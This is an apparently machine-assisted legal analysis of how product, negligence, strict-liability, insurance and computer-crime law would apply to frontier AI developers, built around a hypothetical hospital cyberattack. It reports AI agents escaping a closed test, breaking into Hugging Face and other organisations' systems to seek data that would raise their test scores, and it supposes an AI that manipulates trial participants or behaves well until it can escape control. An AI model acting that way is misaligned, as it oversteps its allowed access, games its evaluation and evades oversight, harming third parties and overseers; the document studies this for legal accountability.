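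The main American statute, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, is narrower. It covers "articles" for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation, and it imposes no general duty to sell only safe ones. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set standards for particular products. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Commission immediately, and the Commission can order a recall after a hearing. A toy with a built-in chatbot is clearly a consumer product, but it is doubtful whether a model that customers reach through a website is an "article". Congress would probably have to amend the Act before the Commission could order the developer of such a model to repair its safeguards.

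### Britain's duty to people other than employees

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies in Great Britain, covers employers whether or not they supply a product. Every employer must conduct its business so that, so far as is "reasonably practicable", it does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Breach of section 3 is a crime with an unlimited fine, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

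The case for applying this duty to an AI laboratory is that courts have read it broadly. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. A conviction does not require proof that anyone was hurt. The Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction in 1993 because its cooling system had exposed passers-by to a risk of legionella, although prosecutors had not shown that anyone inhaled the bacteria. The duty covers how an employer works as well as what it sells, so it could apply to training and internal tests at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Most product law does not cover those activities.

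However, prosecutors must prove a real risk to health or safety, not a fanciful one, which is hard when experts disagree about whether a hazard exists. The developer could also argue that the gang created the danger to the patient and that it only supplied a general tool. The standard is also vague, because courts usually judge what is practicable partly by good practice in the industry, which AI developers largely write themselves. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, has far more experience with building sites and chemical plants than with AI models.

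Section 3 seems most usable where a laboratory creates a specific physical danger, for example by letting an untested model control equipment that handles pathogens. A prosecution over the hospital attack is conceivable, but its outcome would be uncertain. The rule exists but is unclear, and clarifying it would help mainly with work done in Great Britain.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

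The dead patient's family has a better chance under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that an older product substantially modified after that date may fall under the new rules.

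The Directive lists software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud services, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) records that the German government took the same view of its implementing bill. The developer therefore cannot avoid the Directive by calling its model an online service. It might instead argue that the malware was only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. The family would answer that the defect was in the safeguards, which are software.

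A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and whether the product can keep learning after sale. Anyone who suffers injury can claim, even a patient who never used the model. People cannot reasonably expect a general-purpose model to resist every criminal, but they can more plausibly expect the developer to fix a trick it has known about for two months. The testers' report is therefore the family's best evidence.

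The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the family has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the damage in question. The family could cite the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks, though the developer would dispute that this is a product-safety requirement.
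- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

The developer may rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party such as the gang, but this rule helps the family only if the defect also contributed to the death. If the gang could have obtained the same help from a rival's model, the developer would argue that better safeguards would not have prevented the death. That argument grows stronger as capable models become easier to obtain, and it could well defeat the family's claim.

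Another defence matters more for frontier AI than for most goods. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The testers' report defeats this defence in the hospital case. The defence might succeed if the model had a dangerous ability that nobody in the field knew how to detect, a possibility that worries many researchers. Member states can exclude the defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so while Germany keeps it.

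A developer that publishes its model's weights can also be harder to hold liable. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not qualify, since supplying a free product can still be a commercial activity. But if the gang had removed the safeguards from its own copy, the developer could argue that the defect arose after release. Software makers normally lose that argument while they still control the product, but a developer that can no longer update or switch off the copies has a stronger case that it has given up control.

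### The hospital's losses and the AI Liability Directive

The hospital suffered the largest financial loss but cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property and data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A developer could therefore owe little under this law for a cyberattack that cost businesses billions but injured no one.

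The hospital would have to sue under national rules on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier for companies as well as individuals. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped the hospital, but it would still have had to prove fault.

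According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid wider concern about over-regulation. Each member state's law still governs these claims, so the hospital's prospects depend on which one it is in.

### Which states have carried out the Directive

A directive, like a treaty, depends on national law to carry it out, and a claimant generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. The deadline for that national law was 9 December 2026, and many governments were late preparing for it.

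Reed Smith's late-summer survey found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government said it would meet the deadline.

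Germany's act goes further than the Directive by letting courts also order third parties, including suppliers and product-safety authorities, to disclose documents unless they have a right to refuse. In the hospital case, the family might use this to obtain an outside firm's test report on the model. In a state that has not yet implemented the Directive, the family would have to rely on older national law, under which the status of software is less certain.

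Britain is further behind because it no longer has to follow EU directives. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to include software and AI systems in the country's strict-liability regime, however customers receive them. The consultation runs until January 2027, the Commission expects to report late that year, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

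In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, which judges have developed case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found that courts had usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. Fathom, an AI-policy organisation, explains that ordinary negligence generally applies if a model is only a service.

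*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of product-liability law for a chatbot. A mother sued in a federal court in Florida after her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product claims to proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. These accounts are largely compatible, because the judge was deciding whether the claims could go forward if the allegations were true, and the parties settled before any ruling on the merits. *Garcia* is therefore useful to later claimants but does not bind other courts.

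San Francisco's Superior Court has coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, which are a larger test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, five of which concern deaths. According to National Law Review, OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as a "software based service". If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the product claims could fail. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI also pleads strict product liability.

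Cases in which a user harmed someone else are closer to the hospital attack. One coordinated suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit for the son's estate continue alongside it, but that ruling was procedural (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In October OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No American court appears to have made a final ruling on whether a general-purpose model is a product.

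OpenAI's point about information has some precedent. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms and sued the publisher of the guidebook they had relied on. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, uses the case to warn that broad liability would make developers withhold useful answers. But FIRE accepts that a system that acts in the world may raise different issues from one that supplies facts. *Winter* would help the developer considerably if the gang had only asked the model how a certain kind of attack works, but much less if the model had broken into the network itself.

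Courts have also begun to separate the design of software from its content. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, reasoning that the design features had injured her regardless of what she saw. That reasoning would help the patient's family present weak safeguards as a design fault. But the order concerned free speech and an immunity for online platforms, and did not settle whether an app is a product. Meta has said it expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

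Congress could end the uncertainty by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. In September 2026 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, including cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### What the family would have to prove in America

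If the court accepts that the model is a product, the family still has to show a defect. States use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits simple products better than AI models, since most people have no settled expectation of how well a model should resist misuse by a skilled criminal.

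Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The family could propose a filter that blocks the known trick, or a rule that only verified security professionals may use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The developer would reply that security staff use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so a restriction would also hinder defenders. That objection is weaker against a narrow fix for a known trick than against a demand to remove the abilities altogether. California law is more favorable to claimants because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the family shows that the design caused the death, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

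The gang's crime is a bigger obstacle to the family's claim in the United States than in Europe. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have weakened that defence by publishing safety frameworks that often name cyberattacks as a danger. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ similarly over AI, so the family could have a strong case in one state and no case in another.

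The hospital's own product-liability claim would probably fail in many states because courts generally do not allow such claims for purely financial loss. The claim would be stronger if the hospital's machines were physically damaged. Without such damage, the hospital would need a different legal theory, such as negligence.

### A model that never reached the market

Most of this law would not apply if the malware had come from the developer's own agents, which had escaped during an internal test of an unreleased model. The patient would still have died, but the family would have no customer or sale to cite in a claim.

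Under Article 11 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The family may be able to defeat this defence even if the model was never released. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer that uses an unreleased model for commercial work at its Paris office may therefore have put it into service. The family would have more difficulty if the model was used in Paris for a research test, because the developer would deny that this was commercial use. If the developer had used the model only in San Francisco, it would not have put it into service under the Directive, even if the hospital was in Berlin.

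American product liability has a similar limit because it traditionally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a company whose model creates a computer worm that escapes a test. They base the company's possible liability on negligence, which does not require a sale.

### How product law answers the six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
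|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Makers and sellers of consumer products; online models uncertain | Before and after sale | Sell only safe products, report accidents, recall | Risks to consumers' health and safety | National authorities | Products on the EU market |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Makers and sellers of consumer "articles"; online models doubtful | Mainly once a product is on sale | Meet any specific standards, report serious defects, recall | Injury from consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Commission | US market |
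| UK Health and Safety at Work Act, section 3 | Employers | While they conduct their business, including before release | Reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable | Risks to health or safety; application to AI untested | Health and Safety Executive and the criminal courts | Mainly work in Great Britain |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some importers and distributors, through national law | After damage from a product on the market or in service | Compensate without proof of fault | Death, injury, private property and data | Injured people in national courts | Products on the EU market, wherever the maker is |
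| US state product liability | Sellers and distributors, if AI is a product | After injury from a product they supplied | Compensate for a defect | Mainly injury and property damage | Injured people in state or federal courts | Varies by state |

A frontier developer could probably afford to compensate one family, but an attack that disabled every hospital in a country might cost more than the company owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. The Directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for victims of an insolvent manufacturer, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

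## Checking negligence and strict liability

Negligence law applies to a developer whether or not it has sold anything. Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury to others must take reasonable care, and this duty covers AI laboratories even if no statute mentions them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers negligence the only kind of tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence also covers conduct that product law mostly misses, such as deploying a model internally or carelessly storing model weights that a thief then copies.

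A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. We can apply these elements to both versions of the hospital attack described earlier. In the gang version, criminals used a trick the developer already knew about. In the escape version, the developer's own agents got out of an internal test.

### Duty and breach

The family can establish a duty more easily in the escape version. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), Britain's highest court held that officers guarding young offenders could owe a duty of care to the owner of a yacht that the offenders damaged after escaping. A laboratory that lets agents out of a test is in a similar position. The gang version is harder, because judges sometimes rule on policy grounds that a business owes no duty for what its customers do. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has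 a driving licence.

To prove a breach, the family must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter against the known trick would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The filter would avoid an expected loss of $10 million a year, so a careful company would install it. Jurors rarely do this calculation, and nobody can estimate the probabilities for frontier AI with much confidence.

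Courts rely heavily on what other companies do when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, advise developers that they are more likely to be found negligent if they skip common precautions without substituting equally rigorous ones. Their examples of common precautions include testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use a model and securing its weights. Breaching a safety statute, such as California's SB 53, can also be strong evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

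The developer's own safety framework can also be evidence. If the company promised to fix reported tricks within a week but took two months, the family can show the jury that promise. American courts generally treat such internal rules as evidence of what was feasible, but not as the legal standard. A vague framework helps a developer less here than under SB 53, because the jury can compare the developer's conduct with its competitors'.

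Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, already have legal force through negligence law. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a jury may give a voluntary standard little weight and will consider it only after someone has been hurt.

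The family must also find out what happened inside the laboratory. American procedure lets claimants demand internal documents, and the early chatbot suits suggest that they can learn a lot this way. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. But obtaining this evidence is expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer negligence without further proof when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Courts already allow similar inferences in other accidents, so they could adopt this rule without new legislation.

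### Causation and a third party's crime

The family must then show that reasonable care would have prevented the death. In the escape version, the developer's records may show what the agents did. In the gang version, the family may never learn that the gang used an AI model, let alone which one.

As in a product claim, the gang's crime complicates causation, and much depends on whether the crime was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey note that many of the feared harms are new in kind and have never happened, which helps the developer, although the precautions that leading companies already take against misuse suggest that they foresaw it. The developer's argument that a third party's crime caused the harm is weakest when the crime is the theft of model weights, because preventing theft is the reason for securing them.

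Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to be liable for misuse in the way nuclear operators are. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. This is a sensible model for legislation, but courts do not have to follow it in ordinary negligence cases.

In the escape version there is no criminal to blame, and under California law a developer could not avoid civil liability by blaming the agents instead. Assembly Bill 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

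### Losses that negligence law does not cover

The patient's death clearly counts as damage, but most of the hospital's loss may not. Whether wiped data counts as damaged property is unsettled. The rule against recovering purely financial loss, which could defeat the hospital's product claim, also applies in negligence, with some exceptions.

This rule matters more as the harm grows. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack that shut down thousands of companies could cause mostly this kind of loss, and the developer would owe nothing for much of it.

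Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. His example is an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the customer may have no claim against anyone, since the loss is only financial and the agent is not a legal person.

### How much the duty demands

Supporters of negligence law have a strong case that it already binds developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts can judge each new precaution as the technology changes, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules. Obeying regulations alone does not protect a company from liability, so negligence law can demand more than a statute does. Companies may also find it harder to influence the many courts that decide these cases than a single agency.

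In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil replies that the duty is much narrower than this suggests. He argues that developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. When a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Weil likewise expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not to question its decision to build a powerful system that nobody fully understands.

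Weil's argument has little effect on the original gang case, where the developer knew about the trick and could have blocked it. But if the gang had invented a new trick, a developer that had done all the usual testing would probably win, even if its engineers had expected someone to get past the safeguards eventually. The tugboat decision does not fully resolve this problem, because radios already existed and worked, while no one has yet invented a comparable safeguard against some of the worst AI risks.

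The dispute is over whether a court would treat the release itself as careless. Ramakrishnan thinks it could, since negligence law covers handing over something dangerous even if it has no defect. For example, a person who lends his car to a drunk friend may be liable even if the car works perfectly. Weil is probably right that courts will seldom question a decision to train a model, but his argument is weaker when a developer releases a model that it knows poses a specific danger. The law here is unsettled enough that in 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, began a project on civil liability for AI.

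### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would make developers pay for harm they cause even if they had been careful. Common-law courts have imposed strict liability on some dangerous activities since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts now apply it to activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Under the American Law Institute's current formulation, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

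Under the first condition, developers who say that no amount of care makes their models safe support the case for strict liability, but saying that careful work is enough raises the standard of care that a jury will expect of them. A court might still decide that negligence law is adequate. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak near Chicago, because careful handling would have prevented it.

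The second condition is also doubtful. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The Institute's commentary treats electricity supply as common even though few companies run the power lines, and a court could treat AI the same way. Ramakrishnan adds that as more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to claim that the activity is uncommon.

Strict liability is also harder to apply to a released model, because courts usually refuse to impose it on the maker of a dangerous object once someone else controls the object. It therefore fits the escape scenario better than the gang scenario, since the developer still controlled the model when it escaped. Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation, but they rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

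There is also a dispute about whether strict liability would be good policy. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their models, and Ramakrishnan argues that making them pay for all the harm would lead them to withhold useful answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might train its model to refuse such questions. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse that particular question. His argument is persuasive for everyday uses but weaker against a rule limited to, say, a model's ability to design new pathogens. Courts applying a limited rule would, however, have to distinguish dangerous abilities from ordinary ones, for example dangerous hacking from ordinary bug-finding.

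### The model bill of July 2026

A legislature could settle the question by statute. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any American state could adopt, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

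- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill would cover companies that have done a training run above a computing threshold, provisionally set at 10^26 operations, and that have a model capable of such harm. Because the threshold applies to the company's largest run, a small but dangerous model from the same company would also be covered. If several frontier developers contributed to the model that caused the harm, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if somebody else had modified the model. Companies that only use or resell a model would not be liable, and developers could not shift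 the cost to them by contract.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories control the evidence. The bill would solve that problem, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be just as difficult after a biological attack. It would not help the family in the hospital case, because one death is far below the threshold and a week's failure at a single hospital would probably not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The family would still rely on older law, which the bill preserves.

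The thresholds also create an odd result for ordinary use, because a developer could reach 100 deaths through the combined operation of its models over twelve months. A medical chatbot might save thousands of lives among its millions of users but also give plausible, mistaken advice that leads to 100 deaths. On a literal reading, the developer would be strictly liable for those deaths, which is the outcome Ramakrishnan fears. The drafters could avoid this by adding together only deaths with a common, abnormal cause.

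Some companies want legislators to reduce liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for disasters on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Such protection has precedents. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* mentions liability waivers for Covid vaccines and rocket launches. But SB 3444 would protect a developer that was careless but not reckless, so for the largest harms it would remove the duty of reasonable care that negligence law now imposes.

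### What a company stands to lose

A developer's limited wealth weakens both negligence and strict liability as deterrents. If its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. But if the company can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected payment is $100 million a year, one hundredth of the expected loss to society.

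Now suppose a safety measure costs $500 million a year and halves the risk. It saves society an expected $5 billion a year, so under Learned Hand's formula the company is negligent if it omits the measure. Under strict liability, the measure reduces the damages the company can expect to pay by only $50 million. Under negligence, it saves the company at most $100 million, assuming that adopting the measure frees the company from liability. Either way, the threat of damages is too small to make a company that cared only about money spend the $500 million, even though it has a legal duty to take care.

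Real companies care about more than liability payments. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the payments themselves. Executives also have ordinary moral reasons not to cause a disaster.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes that the company estimates the risk correctly. If its executives believe the chance is 1 in 100,000, they will expect a bill of only $1 million a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release powerful models may be those that most underestimate the danger. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

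Liability can even discourage a developer from investigating its risks, because claimants may later use its written findings against it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. A statute that requires testing would reduce the problem, since a developer could no longer protect itself by not investigating.

### Punitive damages for near misses

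Weil proposes making companies pay for the catastrophes they narrowly avoid. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate the injured participants and also pay punitive damages, a sum beyond the claimant's loss, for the much greater disaster that a system with the same tendencies might have caused.

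The effect depends on how common near misses are. In the example above, the company can pay $100 billion of the $10 trillion, so punitive damages must cover the other $9.9 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each award must be $9.9 billion. Near misses would then occur about once a year, and the company would face roughly the full expected loss of $10 billion a year. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award must be $990 billion, almost ten times what the company can pay.

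Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that his proposal would fail at the lower one. He also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the proposal can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control would cause few of these smaller incidents.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the clinical-trial victims had lost $5 million, an award of $9.9 billion would be almost 2,000 times that. Defenders of Weil's proposal could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But that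 harm was far easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe, which courts have no accepted method for estimating. Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide such incidents, so the proposal would need reliable incident reporting to work.

### Compulsory insurance

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI liability and insurance markets, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. If the law required the company in the example to carry $1 trillion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be $1 billion a year, ten times the company's expected bill without insurance. If the insurer halved the premium when the company halved the risk, the company would save $500 million a year, just enough to pay for the safety measure.

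Probably no one would sell that much cover. Industry estimates put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, below $1 trillion, and that capital also has to back cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers normally cap what they will pay and may be unable to price an unprecedented risk. They also report doubts about how well insurers monitor their customers.

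Compulsory insurance looks more useful for harms in the millions or billions, where an insurer could check a developer's precautions before setting a premium. The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance or prove they could pay a judgment.

### A nuclear-style pool

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps their liability at that amount, and Congress decides whether to provide more. By comparison, the Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

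If five AI developers each promised $20 billion to such a pool, and liability were capped at the total of $100 billion, victims could collect the full $100 billion even when the responsible company was bankrupt, and probably faster than through the courts. But that company would pay only $20 billion, so its expected bill would fall from $100 million to $20 million a year. Weil objects to the nuclear model because a cap helps to compensate victims but weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

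The pool would give the other four developers a reason to watch the riskiest one. Nuclear operators created a body to inspect each other's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly because a disaster at one plant threatened them all. AI companies would find this harder, since they compete directly and guard their methods. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a cap to companies that obtain federal safety certification. That could offset the weaker incentive, but preventing accidents would then depend mostly on certification.

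### When nobody is left to sue

If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to claim compensation, and if it caused enough destruction to end the rule of law, survivors would have nowhere to bring a claim. A company's expected legal bill for such an outcome is therefore zero, however likely the outcome is. Changing the standard of liability or the size of awards would not raise it.

People usually cannot claim damages from a company for exposing them to danger until they have been harmed. A court can sometimes order the company to stop before any harm occurs, but the claimant generally has to show that serious harm is imminent.

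Even defenders of negligence law want other rules alongside it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability can usefully add to regulation but not replace it, and Ramakrishnan calls for government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks beforehand. Weil prefers liability as the main tool, but would consider requiring approval before release, as for new medicines, if near misses turn out to be rare.

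### The six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who foreseeably endangers others, including developers | Duty at every stage; damages only after harm | Reasonable care | Mainly injury and property damage | Injured people in the courts | Varies by state and country |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity; AI developers untested | After harm | Compensate regardless of care | Harm from the abnormal danger | Injured people in the courts | Varies by state and country |
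| Model bill, if a state adopts it | Frontier developers | After catastrophic harm | Compensate regardless of care | Harm above the bill's thresholds | Victims and the state attorney general | Harm in the state, or a model available there |

A court may accept a claim against a foreign developer whose model injured people locally, but the victims will struggle to collect if the company has no assets in the country. Weil suggests treaties under which states would enforce each other's liability judgments. Such treaties would not set a safety standard for AI, and they would help only with harms that a company can afford to pay for.

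## Checking computer-crime and consumer-protection law against the 2026 incidents

Damages do little to prevent a harm too large for the company to pay for. But under criminal law a prosecutor can seek a conviction, and under consumer-protection law a state attorney general can ask a judge to order a company to change how it works. Both can act before a dangerous model goes on sale, so they could reach a developer during testing. American authorities were already using consumer-protection law against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, authorities and campaigners also invoked these laws over how developers test their models.

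### The break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, and it intended to keep the agents in a closed environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for data that would raise their test scores. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to a court complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

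Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*).

The legal cases depend heavily on what OpenAI knew beforehand, and accounts of this differ. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) dates the escape to 9 July. But the complaint, which draws on August reports by OpenAI and METR, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. It also alleges that OpenAI took offline the software the agents had compromised on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

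OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a configuration mistake that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

In June, an OpenAI agent also got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

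### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American federal law against hacking. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. Four of its offences could fit the Hugging Face breach.

| Provision | What the accused must have done | What must have followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | The accused obtained information |
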